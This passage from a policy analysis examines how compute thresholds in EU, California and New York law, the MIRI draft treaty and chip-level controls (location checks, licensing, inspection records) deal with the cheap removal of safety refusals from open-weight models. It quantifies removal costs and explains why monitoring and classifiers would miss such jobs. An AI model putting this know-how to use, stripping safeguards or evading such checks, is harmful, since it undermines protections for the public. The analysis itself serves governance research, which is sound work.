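The European Commission holds that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could plausibly alter its systemic risk with almost no compute, so this principle may cover changes that the one-third test misses. The one-third figure is also only "indicative", and the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the deciding test and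 notes that most fine-tuning will not reach it.

A modifier who becomes a provider could still remove refusals. For a model without systemic risk, they would mainly have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. Some of these duties don't apply if the modified model is free and open-source. Someone who removes refusals from a model for private use is not a provider, because a provider has to supply the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for the model. A site that only hosts the model isn't the provider either.

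Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that the EU AI Act recognises as influencing systemic risk. The Commission also does not accept safeguards, such as trained refusals, as grounds for exempting a highly capable model. It justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, and after three years of published experiments, the removal of refusals is foreseeable. The Act therefore gives the developer of an open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP a reason, before release, to test a version with its refusals removed.

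### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a higher threshold. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

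New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses nearly the same definition. The original version also required that the computing cost more than $100 million, and it separately covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped both provisions. The distillation clause could have covered some models made with little compute, but removing refusals from an existing model is not distillation.

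Counting later fine-tuning toward the threshold stops a developer from keeping its main training run just below the limit and then continuing to train under another name. It makes no practical difference to the removal of refusals, which takes very little compute. Pretraining Llama 3 70B took about a sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and Volkov's run would add one part in 7.5 million to that. A run that small could push a model over the threshold only if its developer had stopped within one part in 120 million of it.

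The laws are less clear when the original model is already over the threshold. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a user removes its refusals. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model. The modified copy's total is above 10^26 FLOP, so read very literally, the definition covers the user. But the user supplied less than a two-hundred-millionth of the compute, and it would be odd to say they trained the model. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the total counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which fits a company building on an earlier model much better than someone editing a downloaded one. The more natural reading is that the user has no duty under either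 law.

Even the literal reading would have few consequences. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, explains that California has a separate category for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York likewise requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols. Hobbyists and startups that remove safety training from models are unlikely to qualify as large developers.

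### An earlier bill that named the removal of safeguards

California came closer to addressing the removal of safety training in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a version with one compute threshold for training a new model and another for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. In that version, a new state agency would have set both thresholds starting in 2027. The bill's definition of "post-training modification" explicitly included removing safeguards against hazardous misuse.

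Fine-tuning a covered model with more compute than the second threshold would have created a new covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible. In an earlier draft, archived by LegiPlex, a developer seeking an exemption from some of the bill's duties had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability, and that assurance had to account for possible modifications of this kind.

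This approach fits the measured costs better than the current laws do. If anyone can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars, a developer that publishes the weights should expect that someone will. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss with its refusals trained away are roughly the kind of evidence such a duty would require.

The objection is that the developer would be held responsible for what strangers do. No published defence reliably prevents the removal of safety training, so a developer whose model was hazardous without it could comply only by withholding the weights or by building a model that lacked the dangerous knowledge. Supporters of open models could fairly call this a restriction on publishing. Whether it is justified depends on how dangerous the model is without its safety training, which can't be determined from the compute needed to remove it.

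### A draft treaty that limits post-training

The strictest thresholds appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. No government has adopted either proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

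The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval or monitoring. The draft would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training would include any training of a model that existed before the agreement, such as fine-tuning a downloaded copy of Llama 3.

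The post-training ban allows about 120,000 times the compute of Volkov's run, and the monitoring threshold is 12,000 times that run's compute. Scher and colleagues write that preventing "large modifications" is feasible, but that stopping people from using released weights is not. They do not claim to prevent small changes to published models.

The draft would restrict some large modifications. The attacker that OpenAI's researchers imagined could rent about 426,000 H100-hours with a million dollars. At a third of the chip's peak rate, that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or five times the post-training limit. O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore filtered biology knowledge took 1.24 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/800 of the monitoring threshold. The treaty could therefore stop a very large effort to improve a model whose safety training has been removed, but people would remain free to remove that training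 or teach the model a narrow subject.

Countries would also have to move every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s into a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. If each chip takes 45 minutes to remove the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model, it can do 32 removals a day, and the largest unregistered cluster can do

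16 × 32 = 512.

This is probably an underestimate, because Volkov used an A100, and the H100's peak rate is about three times the A100's. In practice, safety training only has to be removed from a model once if the modified weights are then shared.

The cluster limit constrains memory more than speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, which is enough for Kimi K2's published weights of just over 1,100 GB. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so some of its weights would have to stay in slower, ordinary memory. Someone could also rent enough chips to hold all the weights in a registered facility, where a run below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

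### The thresholds compared

The table compares each threshold with the upper limit for Volkov's run, so the true multiples are higher.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Threshold in FLOP | Multiple of the removal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: monitoring of training | Proposal | 10^22 | 12,000 |
| EU: modifying a model without systemic risk, original compute unknown | Guideline | 3.3 × 10^22 | 40,000 |
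| MIRI draft: ban on post-training | Proposal | 10^23 | 120,000 |
| MIRI draft: ban on training | Proposal | 10^24 | 1.2 million |
| EU: modifying Llama 3 70B | Guideline | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 million |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | Law | 10^25 | 12 million |
| California and New York: frontier model | Law, from January 2027 in New York | 10^26 | 120 million |

The thresholds in the last two rows apply to a model's total training compute, including what the original developer used, so a removal run would add only a tiny amount.

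### What a lower threshold would catch

A threshold for modifications low enough to cover the removal of refusals would also cover ordinary fine-tuning, which takes as much compute or more. The next table compares the compute used by removal runs with that used by some everyday uses of the same kinds of model. Except for Volkov's two upper limits, the figures follow from the rules of thumb given earlier and assume 500-token examples, one pass over the data, and 50 tokens per request for measuring the refusal direction.

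| Job | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Measuring the refusal direction of a 70-billion-parameter model with 256 requests | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| Removing refusals from a 13-billion-parameter model with 100 examples | 3.9 × 10^15 |
| Having a 70-billion-parameter model read a 100,000-word book | 1.9 × 10^16 |
| Training an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on a shop's 3,000 customer emails | 4.8 × 10^16 |
| Removing refusals from Llama 3 8B (Volkov) | At most 9.4 × 10^16 |
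| Removing refusals from Llama 3 70B (Volkov) | At most 8.4 × 10^17 |
| Training an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 medical notes | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of a minority language | 4.8 × 10^18 |

A threshold of 10^17 FLOP would probably cover Volkov's larger run, but it would miss the other three removal jobs. It would also cover the hospital and the language project. At the cheapest late-2026 rate, 10^17 FLOP costs about ten cents if the chip runs at peak speed, so the rule would apply to almost anyone who spent more than that on fine-tuning.

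A threshold would have to be as low as about 10^15 FLOP to cover every removal in the table. An A100 can perform that many operations in just over three seconds. The shop would then have to report its work too. Having the model read a book takes ten times as much compute as measuring its refusal direction, and both consist only of forward passes. A compute threshold low enough to cover the measurement would therefore also cover ordinary use of the model. A rule limited to training could miss removals that rely on this measurement.

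A regulator that lowered the threshold this far would receive many reports about harmless work and few from people who wanted to misuse a stripped model. To find those who didn't report, it would have to inspect what people do on single chips. Scher and colleagues think their cluster limit may need to be lowered to eight H100s, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. Even a limit of one H100 would miss Volkov's run, which used an A100, because an A100 has about a third of an H100's computing capacity and no more memory. Scher and colleagues also reject monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable, whether or not it would work.

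A law could instead define the act it covers, as SB 1047 did with the removal of safeguards, regardless of the compute used. Such a law would not cover the hospital or the shop. It could also reach companies that openly sell access to models stripped of safeguards, or accounts that publish them under their own names, because the authorities would not have to detect the computing. It would do little about copies kept private. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat security researchers who remove refusals for legitimate reasons.

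### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds generally have a more modest aim for them than catching people who modify models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend them as an initial filter for choosing which models need closer scrutiny. They regard compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, but developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. Regulators can then use tests and risk assessments to decide what a particular developer should do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise attributes their use in legislation mainly to how easily they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, even if imperfectly.

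This defence holds even though removing refusals takes little compute. Removal seldom makes a model much more capable, so the original training compute is as good a guide to the modified copy's abilities as it was to the released model's. A developer that has to assess a model can also test a version without refusals for very little extra compute, which makes the closer scrutiny easier. However, the same threshold cannot be expected to find the people who remove refusals afterwards, because they use so little compute.

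Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is more critical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that developers can improve a model considerably after pretraining using little additional compute. The removal experiments support part of this argument. Volkov removed most of Llama 3 70B's refusals with less than a seven-millionth of its pretraining compute. If refusals help limit a model's risk, removing them can raise that risk sharply while adding almost nothing to the model's total training compute.

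Her argument that thresholds go out of date needs different evidence, because it concerns how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026 would match one trained with 10^25 in 2023, while falling well below the EU's threshold. The compute needed to remove safety training has no bearing on this trend, and it would remain a problem for regulators even if the trend stopped.

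Compute thresholds can also miss open-weight models that people have good reason to test with refusals removed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b. Both are below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so their developers have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the models. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss with refusals removed anyway, but Casper and colleagues found no sign of such tests in DeepSeek's documentation.

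Political pressure in Europe has mostly been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the figure. A higher threshold would spare developers whose models are no longer among the most advanced. If those models have open weights, it could also remove the developers' main legal reason to test how they behave after someone spends a few dollars removing their safety training.

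## Controls built into chips and data centres

Compute thresholds depend largely on developers reporting their own figures. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed checks that would run on the chips themselves or in the data centres around them, and so rely less on the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes 20 such mechanisms and rates several of the most ambitious as still needing years of research. Most were designed for large clusters, and few could detect a job as small as Volkov's removal of safety training, which used one chip for 45 minutes.

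### Export limits and location checks

Export limits determine which countries can buy advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called such controls "lackluster as a stand-alone solution" because controls broad enough to work also harm American firms. Smugglers also get around them. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

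Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 in response to smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), the options are facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. An industry association that includes Nvidia had called tracking "potentially infeasible", but a sponsor of the bill said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it.

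The Act was not yet law as of the latest report. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Nvidia had announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can report where their processors are.

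A server can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, then measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the method needs a secret key inside each chip, which an owner with physical access might be able to extract.

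None of this would reveal the removal of safety training, because the location check shows only where a chip is, and the removal does not require moving it. The Act also covers only chips outside the United States, so it would not apply to a processor rented in Ohio. Rehman objects that the text calls for periodic inspections rather than surprise ones, which would give owners time to hide what they had done. Surprise inspections would help find missing chips, but a chip used to remove safety training would still be in its reported location.

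Limits on chip sales do little more to prevent the removal of safety training. A companion bill would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, but Volkov used an A100, two generations older, and Young edited small models on a consumer graphics card. Anyone in a restricted country can also download a model whose safety training somebody else has removed.

### Usage licences

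A usage licence would make a chip stop or slow down unless a regulator had recently authorised it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied a version called offline licensing, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes RAND's work as the most comprehensive on mechanisms of this kind.

At 1% of full speed, Volkov's 45-minute run would take 75 hours, and the five-minute run on the smaller model would take a little over eight. An attacker could wait that long. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which on a thousand chips is 88 days at full speed and 24 years at 1%, too long for a developer to wait. The slowdown would therefore strongly deter pretraining but be only a minor nuisance to someone removing refusals. A licence that halted the chip altogether would stop both,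 but it would also block every other use of the chip.

Most removals would take place on licensed chips anyway. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a finite budget of FLOP, which the owner would have to renew. Volkov's run takes 45 minutes on an A100, so a budget that covers one day of normal work would allow 32 removals, and a 30-day budget 960. To prevent even one removal, the regulator would have to ration chips in portions of less than an hour, and would still need some way to tell what each portion was for.

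Licensing could arrive sooner than most chip-level controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that chipmakers could deliver as an update to the chip's built-in software, possibly within a year for chips that already have certain security features. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, such updates are very unlikely to withstand a government that wants to defeat them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a sturdier design that spreads 10,000 small locks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, the locks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. But such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread, and it would not affect the A100s already in use.

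Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could hijack a remote off-switch, and that governments could abuse it. They would consider using one only where the expected harm is extremely high. An off-switch would do almost nothing to prevent the removal of refusals, so that condition would be hard to meet here.

### Limits on links between chips

Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. RAND's other mechanism, Fixed Set, would let a chip communicate at full speed only with an authorised group of chips and would slow its links to all others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. Sastry and colleagues see an advantage over export bans, since a foreign buyer could have powerful chips without being able to combine them into a large cluster.

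Removing safety training on one chip uses no links between chips. The largest models need about eight processors, which are normally in the same server and would presumably be in the same authorised group. Even a job split between two groups would hardly slow down. In the earlier example of fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 5 million tokens, if the intermediate values passed between the two halves took up 16 kilobytes per token, the job would transfer 80 GB in the forward pass and another 80 GB in the backward pass. At the restricted speed, this would take under three minutes in total.

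Limits on link speed might also be getting less effective at restricting large training runs. Startups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would block frontier training without obstructing other scientific computing.

### Records of what chips have done

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed plan for recording what chips are used for. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory and store a hash, a short code that matches only that copy. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the hashes and have the owner prove that the hashed weights came from a permitted run. Governments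 would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build a cluster from unregistered chips.

The inspectors do not have to check every chip, because a large run leaves traces on thousands of them. If a job used k of a country's C chips and inspectors check s of them at random, the chance that they check at least one chip from the job is

P = 1 − (1 − k/C)^s

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 of a million chips. A run on 10,000 chips uses 1% of the total, so the probability P that they check at least one of its chips is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996%. For a job on a single chip, P is 0.1%.

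Checking the right chip only helps if its firmware saved a copy while the job was running. In Shavit's example, each chip saves one every ten days on average. A chip therefore has a 95% chance of saving at least one copy during a 30-day training run, but a 0.3% chance during a 45-minute job. The table combines this probability with the probability of checking the right chip.

| Job | Chance that inspectors check one of its chips | Chance that they find a copy of its weights |
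|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for 30 days | 99.996% | 99.99% |
| 100 chips for 30 days | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 8 chips for one hour | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 1 chip for 45 minutes | 0.1% | 0.0003% |

The last figure is about one in 320,000. More inspectors would not help much. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so a 90% chance of checking one particular chip among a million within a year would take 900 inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Even an inspector who checked the right chip would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a copy. Raising that chance to 95% would require each chip to save its memory, up to 80 GB, every 15 minutes. The owners would then have to store up to 7.7 terabytes per chip per day.

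The plan is much more practical for its intended purpose of catching large training runs. Shavit calculates that, with 10 million chips worldwide, about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run within 30 days of its end. Shavit says that the plan does not cover small-scale training, including fine-tuning existing models, and that enforcing rules on personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

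The records are reliable only to the extent that the chips keeping them are secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that checks inside the chip offer the clearest view of what it computes but face severe, unsolved security problems, and that fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Shavit expects physical inspections to reveal most tampering, but they cannot reveal anything about the hundreds of thousands of chips that companies sold before such a scheme existed, many of which lack the necessary security features.

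### Why a removal looks like ordinary fine-tuning

Even if an inspector managed to find a complete record of the computation used in a removal, it could look much like a record of harmless fine-tuning. For example, two customers of a cloud company could fine-tune the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same kind of chip, one training an adapter on 5,000 customer emails with replies and the other on 5,000 harmful questions with answers. Both would load the same published weights, run the same sequence of forward and backward passes, draw about the same power and save an adapter of the same size. Because only the training text was different, the inspector would have to read it, or test the finished model, to know which customer had removed the refusals.

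Automatic classifiers do not currently solve this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power consumption and memory traffic, but this has been shown only where users do not try to disguise their work. Detecting training would also not separate the two customers in the example, because both are training a model.

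Even if a classifier could recognise fine-tuning jobs that remove safety training, most of its alarms would be false. Suppose it classified 95% of removals and 95% of ordinary jobs correctly, and one fine-tuning job in 1,000 was a removal. Among 100,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 removals and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary jobs, so fewer than 2% of the flagged jobs would be removals.

Shavit's plan allows rules about a finished model's behaviour, so a regulator could require every fine-tuned model to pass a refusal test. This would catch the removal of safety training on monitored chips. But Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can also weaken refusals, so the test would catch people who had done nothing wrong as well. Running the test could easily take more computing than the fine-tuning itself.

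Weight editing leaves even less to detect, because it involves no training and its forward passes look like normal use of the model. The edit itself is small enough for any ordinary processor to do.

### What cluster controls are meant to achieve

These results support the objection that controls on large clusters do not protect the public from misuse if anyone can undo a model's safety training on one rented chip. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, concede much of this. They cite the removal of safety training for under $200 by Lermen and colleagues as an example of a danger that arises after training, and they write that compute controls could not reliably cover the hardware needed to create or run a few copies of a model that needs little compute.

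They and Shavit argue in defence of such controls that their purpose is different. The controls govern who can train the most capable models and under what conditions, and so which weights exist for anyone to publish, copy or strip of safety training.

The objection is right about models that are already public, because no control on clusters can recall Llama 3 or make its refusals harder to remove. But removing refusals does not make a model capable, so a person with one chip depends entirely on a developer who had thousands of chips and chose to publish a capable model. Without a model to download, that person would have to pretrain an equivalent of Llama 3 70B, which would cost at least $6 million at the lowest rate given earlier, compared with 82 cents for removing the refusals.

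The defence has a gap at that point because permission to train a model is separate from permission to publish it. A regime that only counted chips and recorded training runs would let a developer release dangerous weights as long as the run was registered. To affect the removal of safety training, the regime would have to attach conditions to publication. Shavit's framework allows for this, since regulators could approve a large run on condition that the developer complies with later rules on the model's use. Such a condition would in effect restrict open-weight release, and supporters of open models would have to be persuaded that it was worth the loss.

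The defence also weakens over time. If the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 10^22 in a little over six years. Sixteen A100s running at a third of their peak rate could do that much computation in about ten weeks. Sastry and colleagues accept that control over any fixed level of capability fades in this way. They reply that the most capable models of the day will still need large clusters, and that society should use those models to prepare defences before the same abilities become widely available. On this view, cluster controls provide a delay, and how useful it is depends on whether anyone prepares during it.

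### A developer outside the regime

A single developer outside the regime could undo much of its effect. Suppose every country but one requires developers to get approval before publishing a highly capable model, and a company in the remaining country publishes one. People everywhere can download it within hours and remove its refusals on a chip that has passed every check described above. The regime would then have restricted developers in its member countries without keeping the capability from anyone.

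This is close to the present situation. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which American rules on developers do not apply to. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. A rule that covered only American developers might therefore delay the spread of a given capability by about that long.

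Export limits are the only chip control that can affect an outside developer, since they restrict what it can train. They may have some effect on the removal of safety training by delaying the models that people would remove it from. The evidence is mixed. According to Asianet Newsable, a House committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed its model with Nvidia chips that it was not supposed to have. If so, the restricted chips were useful for training, but the limits failed to keep DeepSeek from getting them. The committee campaigns for tighter controls, so its conclusion is not impartial.

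Eastland reports that a new US Commerce Department rule takes a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from using clusters abroad that could train advanced models. The rule covers clusters, so a firm denied one might still be able to rent a single processor.

An agreement would therefore have to include every developer that can train models at the level in question. Few developers can train the very largest models, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to agree. Many more can train models a few years behind, and the weights of those models are mostly public already. Cluster controls could achieve what their defenders claim, but only for future models, and only if the agreement covers publication and includes every capable developer.

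### Removal tests before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test the model with its refusals removed. Casper and colleagues call such tests necessary for judging an open-weight model's real risks. A law could require them for models above a certain size or capability, with an outside body checking the results.

The test is more useful to a regulator if it measures what the stripped model can do and how much this adds to what existing open models already offer. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss measured both. Testing only whether the refusals can be removed would tell a regulator little, because researchers have removed them from every model in TamperBench and from nearly every other model they have seriously attacked.

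A test of a model with its safety training removed takes place before the developer decides whether to publish the weights. If the stripped model proves dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights or train a version without the relevant knowledge. The test can therefore influence all removals at once, including those on home computers, although it cannot block any particular one. It does not affect models that are already public or developers whom the law does not cover, and its result can become outdated if someone later finds a better way to bring out a model's abilities.

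The basic test costs about $100 for 40 attempts to remove safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model. The full test, which involves training the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did, costs far more. Legitimate users are unaffected if the model passes, but if it fails they lose a model that most of them would have used harmlessly. A small developer that could not afford the full test might stop publishing weights.

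### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages. It first offers the model as a hosted service, perhaps to selected users, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. Casper and colleagues list staged release among the main safeguards for open models, because the developer can still change its plans while it holds the only copy.

During the hosted stage, nobody can remove the refusals on their own hardware. Customers could still weaken the refusals through a paid fine-tuning service, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the developer could close that service. This protection ends once the weights are public, so staged release delays removals and gives the developer a last chance to reconsider publishing them.

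The delay between offering a model as a hosted service and publishing its weights can be short. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before the planned publication of its weights in July 2026, and the British and American institutes published their joint evaluation in that period. That was enough time to measure the released version's hacking skills, but probably not to observe how criminals might use it. The evaluation did not include a version without refusals.

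The wait matters most to users who need the weights themselves. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company does not benefit from the hosted stage, and neither do researchers who study a model's internal activity, including those working to make refusals harder to remove.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and several proposals would extend this duty to companies that rent out chips. A 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who bought enough computing to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues estimate that this much computing costs at least $100 million. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

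*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and look more closely as the total approaches a legal limit, without reading the customer's data or code. Volkov's run would add only three-quarters of a chip-hour to the count. Closer checks that covered a run this small would have to apply to practically every customer, including a student who spends a dollar on coursework. Sastry and colleagues think checks on large buyers would do almost no harm to privacy, but that judgement depends on leaving small buyers out.

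Universal identity checks would not reveal which customers had removed a model's refusals, for the reasons given above. They could help police if a model without refusals were used in a crime and investigators could trace it to an account. They would miss anyone who used their own graphics card or a provider in a country without such checks.

Chip-hours are more useful for finding businesses that serve stripped models to the public than for detecting the removal itself. A removal takes less than an hour, but an eight-chip server that runs all year uses 70,080 chip-hours, about 93,000 times as many as Volkov's run. At the lowest A100 rate given earlier, that costs about $76,000. A cloud company already knows its larger customers by name and could ask what model they serve and how they check their own users. It can also close accounts, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as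 feasible today and already common. These checks would burden a limited number of businesses, which would have to disclose more about their products, and some could lie about which model they were running.

### Customer checks by companies that host models

A company that offers a model stripped of its safety training through a website can check who its users are, keep records and refuse service. These checks would reach people who lack the hardware to run a large model, including some who would never learn to remove refusals. People could still avoid the checks by running one of the many small models that work on a laptop. Security testers, who are among the most likely legitimate customers, would have to prove who they are and perhaps whom they work for. Professional testers usually have a contract to show, but independent researchers often do not, so a strict check could exclude them.

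Libraries such as Hugging Face could ask for identification before a download or remove stripped models. A few accounts served most of the downloads in Sokhansanj's survey, so action against them would affect most of the recorded traffic. It would not prevent people from stripping models themselves, and others could upload the same files again. Researchers who compare stripped models with the originals, as Young and Fafuła did, would need an exemption or would have to strip the models themselves, which would cost them or anyone else a few dollars for most models.
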